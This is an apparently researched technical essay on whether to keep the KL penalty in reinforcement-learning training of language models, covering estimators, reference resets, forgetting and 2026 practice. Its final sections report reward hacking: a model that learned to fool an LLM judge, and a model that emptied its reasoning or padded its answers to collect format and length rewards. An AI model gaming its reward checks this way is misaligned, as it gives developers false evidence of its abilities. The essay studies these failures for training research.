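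Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, tested the penalty separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the penalty in the reward, with it in the loss, and without it. Training without the penalty was the most stable and gave the best average score on two mathematics benchmarks and a science one. They got a similar result with a Llama model already fine-tuned on example answers. Their 32-billion-parameter model slightly outscored DeepSeek's version on all three benchmarks (48.1% to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME) in a tenth of the training steps, though the two recipes differed in much more than the penalty.

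Hu and colleagues used each batch of answers for exactly one update of the policy and then sampled new ones. This probably helped, because it kept the policy from drifting away from the data it was learning from, which is one of the problems a penalty can prevent.

### Recipes that kept a small penalty

Other projects copied the removal of the penalty, including *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers. But in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the penalty easily collapsed, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented it. The researchers suspected that something about visual-spatial problems caused the collapse.

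NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also kept a KL penalty, with a β of 0.0001. It argues that dropping the penalty suits pretrained models, but that a model that can already reason coherently benefits from the penalty, which keeps its answers varied and its training stable. The Llama result from Hu and colleagues counts against that distinction, although NVIDIA studied much longer training.

At β = 0.0001, the penalty cancels a full reward of 1 only when the policy is 10,000 nats from the reference model, or more than one nat per token over an 8,000-token answer. The optimum is practically the reference model filtered to keep only full-reward answers, so any benefit from the penalty must come from how it shapes individual updates.

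NVIDIA nevertheless reports that as training continues, the KL term can come to dominate and shrink the updates. To fix this, it periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) at the same time. It trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way over eight runs. Average scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles compared with the model it started from.

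NVIDIA credits the resets with much of this progress, but several of them coincided with new data, a changed reward or more samples per problem. The second run gives the clearest evidence, because performance had been deteriorating at the end of the first run and improved after a reset with no other change. But that reset both replaced the reference model and restarted the optimizer, and either could have caused the improvement.

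### Traveling far in small steps

Resetting the reference model lets a policy move further than a fixed reference model would allow. In the earlier example of the one-in-a-million proof, the reward advantage is 1 and β = 0.2. If training reaches the optimum every round and the result becomes the next reference model, each round multiplies the proof's odds by exp(5), about 148.

| Round | Probability of the proof | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original model (nats) |
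|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 13.8 |

With a fixed reference model, the proof would have stayed at 0.015% however long training ran. After k rounds, the policy is at the optimum for β/k relative to the original model. The distances in the third column add up to less than 3 nats, so a team that checked only each round's divergence would badly underestimate how far the policy had moved from the original model.

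The reference model can also follow the policy gradually instead of in jumps. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets the reference model's weights to a running average of the policy's past weights.

PPO's limit on each update also allows the policy to move far from where it started. The usual limit removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% on one batch of data, but a token that starts at one in a million can still reach 50% after 72 increases of 20%.

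A moving reference model therefore controls how fast the policy changes but not where it ends up. It can't preserve the proportions of human text, which the Bayesian argument requires. It also offers little protection against a wrong reward unless someone corrects the reward during training.

### The penalty as a training aid

In the 2022 forum discussion, Christiano mostly cared about how fast the policy changes. He wanted the penalty to keep the policy exploring, and to slow its changes enough for the reward model, and perhaps its human overseers, to keep up. With a fixed automatic check, nothing has to keep up with the policy, but the policy still needs to explore.

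Jacob Hilton suggested that PPO's own limits could replace the penalty, provided training changed the policy only a little. He expected heavier optimization to bring the usual reinforcement learning conflict between trying new things and exploiting what already works. Hu and colleagues have since confirmed that plain PPO can do without the penalty, even in long training. But the conflict Hilton expected also appeared in the early runs behind DAPO, where the policy soon lost so much randomness that its answers to some problems were nearly identical.

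DAPO traces part of the loss of variety in the policy's answers to PPO's limit on how much a token's probability can rise in one step. Under a 20% cap, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. After the researchers raised the cap on increases to 28%, the policy's answers stayed more varied. They had dropped the KL penalty, which helps preserve this variety, so they needed another way to do it.

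*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows a KL penalty acting purely as a training aid. Its controlled experiments train small models from scratch, so there is no earlier model to stay close to and no human knowledge for the penalty to preserve. The penalty in the GRPO baseline (β = 0.04) instead keeps the policy close to the copy that generated the current batch of answers. When the reward was rare and came only at the end of a task, removing this penalty made GRPO's error rise during training instead of falling.

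### The penalty that the code applies

A training run can't sum over every possible answer, so it estimates the KL divergence from the tokens it samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the two most common formulas. For a token with probability π under the policy and p under the reference model, they are

- K1 = log(π/p)
- K3 = p/π − 1 − log(p/π).

K1 and K3 both estimate the KL divergence correctly on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. Either one can go into the reward as a per-token penalty, or into the loss, where the software differentiates it directly. Of these options, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient direction for the KL-regularized objective when the policy trains on answers it has just generated.

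On average, K1 in the loss contributes nothing to the gradient. The reference probability is a constant, so its gradient is zero, and the gradient of the remaining term averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. A team could set a large β and believe it was restraining the policy while only adding noise to the gradient. In the experiments, K1 in the loss sometimes made training unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested.

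GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated how strongly this form of the penalty resists a change in a probability. A positive number in the table means the penalty pushes the probability down.

| Policy's probability relative to the reference | Correct KL penalty | GRPO's usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times higher | 6.9 | 1.0 |
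| 10 times higher | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 times lower | −2.3 | −9 |
| 1,000 times lower | −6.9 | −999 |

GRPO's penalty strongly discourages dropping what the reference model does, but it hardly distinguishes a tenfold increase in an answer's probability from a thousandfold one. A hedge should do the opposite, because the danger lies in rare answers becoming common. Shah and colleagues explain that GRPO's penalty amounts to applying the reversed divergence, KL(reference, policy), at each token. Many runs with "the KL penalty" were therefore not optimizing toward the KL-regularized optimum, and their results provide little evidence about it. This objection applies less to the comparison by Hu and colleagues, because it included a penalty in the reward.

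The correct version, with K1 in the reward, also worked better. Shah and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems with β = 0.05. The Qwen model scored 6% higher (in relative terms) on mathematics with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. The Llama model's relative gains were 16% and 4%. Raising β lowered the scores with both versions. At the highest settings, 0.3 and 1, we would expect the optimum itself to give lower scores on hard problems.

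The penalty was most useful in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from answers written by copies of itself that are several updates old. Training on a number puzzle became unstable without a penalty, while K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, both with β = 0.005, kept it stable. Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the remaining gap between runs with and without a penalty.

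### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

A model trained on one task can lose skills it had before. The KL penalty did not fully prevent this in early RLHF. Lambert recalls that Ouyang and colleagues, who used the penalty, also mixed pretraining text into the last stage of training to recover lost performance on public language benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than tuning on example answers, even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated skills such as common sense and programming. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost intact as the new one improved, while tuning on example answers substantially weakened them with each gain on the new task.

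The best predictor of forgetting was KL(original, tuned), measured only on the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation among the language models. In a small image task, where many runs could finish training, it accounted for 96%, while the size of the weight change accounted for at most 58%.

In that image task, a network was shown a handwritten digit, and any answer that was odd or even to match it counted as correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly accurate set of labels was closest to the original network's answers, and trained a copy on those labels. For a yes-or-no reward, that target is the filtered model. The copy forgot even less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. This is some of the best evidence that the filtered model is a good target, since training on it preserved abilities that the reward didn't measure.

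They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own answers. A method that imitated only the model's correct answers did about as well as GRPO, so learning from mistakes was not essential. They also prove that, under certain conditions, training with a yes-or-no reward and no penalty ends at the perfect policy closest to the original model.

Real training probably doesn't reach the closest solution. The proof treats training as a repeated cycle of filtering the current policy's answers and fitting the network to the result. But Sinha and colleagues showed that with ordinary gradient steps, the likelier of two equally good answers gains probability relative to the other, which would not happen at the closest solution. The image task also suggests that training falls short, because reinforcement learning caused more forgetting than training on the ideal labels.

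Lambert describes a separate experiment on navigation from street images. Models trained with directions such as "north" were then tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while tuning on examples cut it to 1.3%.

Dropping the penalty therefore doesn't mean giving up all closeness to the starting model. The 32-billion-parameter model from Hu and colleagues scored 84.9% on MMLU, slightly above the 83.3% of the pretrained model it came from. But Shenfeld and colleagues studied fairly small models, and they don't know why changing a model's behaviour on a new task damages its old skills, or whether the same happens in the largest models.

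### Practice in 2026

Lambert surveyed 2026 recipes and found that developers are dropping the penalty for models that act over many steps. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. When Lambert and others tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

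In place of the penalty, developers now control the gap between the policy being trained and the one that generated the data. The gap arises because the policy may change several times before an agent finishes a long task, and because the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains. Updates are then based on answers that the current policy might no longer give. In TMax, instability was absent in tasks of fewer than five turns and grew once tasks went beyond ten.

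PPO limits each token's probability ratio, which is a noisy measure of this gap. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to five in a million far exceeds the limit, though the policy has barely changed. DPPO, a newer method, estimates the difference between the two distributions at each token and ignores the tokens where it is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi have their own versions. These methods keep the learning signal reliable, and they would serve the same purpose if the policy had started from random weights.

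### What the choice reveals

Developers have mostly dropped the KL penalty on tasks where a rule can check the answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes the same pattern, and warns that dropping the penalty with learned reward models or language-model judges risks reward hacking. The hedge view predicts this pattern, because if developers valued the reference model's distribution for its own sake, an accurate reward would be no reason to abandon it.

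The decision to drop the KL penalty is weaker evidence against the KL-regularized optimum than it looks, because developers also wanted faster training, lower memory use and one less setting to tune. These reasons would apply even if the optimum were the ideal behavior. A correct penalty with a small β also barely lowers the ideal policy's performance on checkable tasks, so removing it reflects a judgment about the training process rather than the optimum.

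Checked rewards are also wrong more often than people who argue for removing the penalty assume. Lambert considers these rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. But many answers are too varied for a simple rule to check, so developers ask a language model to compare them with the solution. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three such verifiers on answers that a rule-based checker had not already accepted. On average, 21% to 32% of the answers they accepted were wrong, and they rejected 38% to 51% of the correct answers.

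Policies find these errors. In one run from the gradient-regularization paper, a small model trained on grade-school mathematics with a judge that could see the right answer. It still learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed. In the visual-spatial project, the model earned its formatting reward by leaving the reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded its answers with extra formatting marks.

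A penalty would have limited value here. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that closeness to the reference model guarantees a low rate of hacking only if that model rarely hacks and the policy stays very close to it. The optimum keeps accepted answers, including hacks, in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference model fools the check in 1% of attempts, hacks make up about 5% of the optimum's accepted answers on a problem the reference model solves honestly 20% of the time, and 91% on one it solves honestly 0.1% of the time. Keeping the reference proportions therefore gives the least protection on hard problems, where developers most want progress.

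Benchmark scores could also fail to show what the penalty was preserving. The results for DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero are average accuracies over repeated attempts. A model that had lost all but one way of solving each problem, or whose probabilities no longer reflected its uncertainty, could score just as well. A fair test would train the same model with and without a small, correctly implemented penalty, then compare accuracy, calibration, the variety of correct solutions and behavior on unrelated requests. Shah and colleagues come closest to this test. In their results, the penalty's form made its largest difference for Qwen on subjects outside the training data, which a mathematics score would not have measured.
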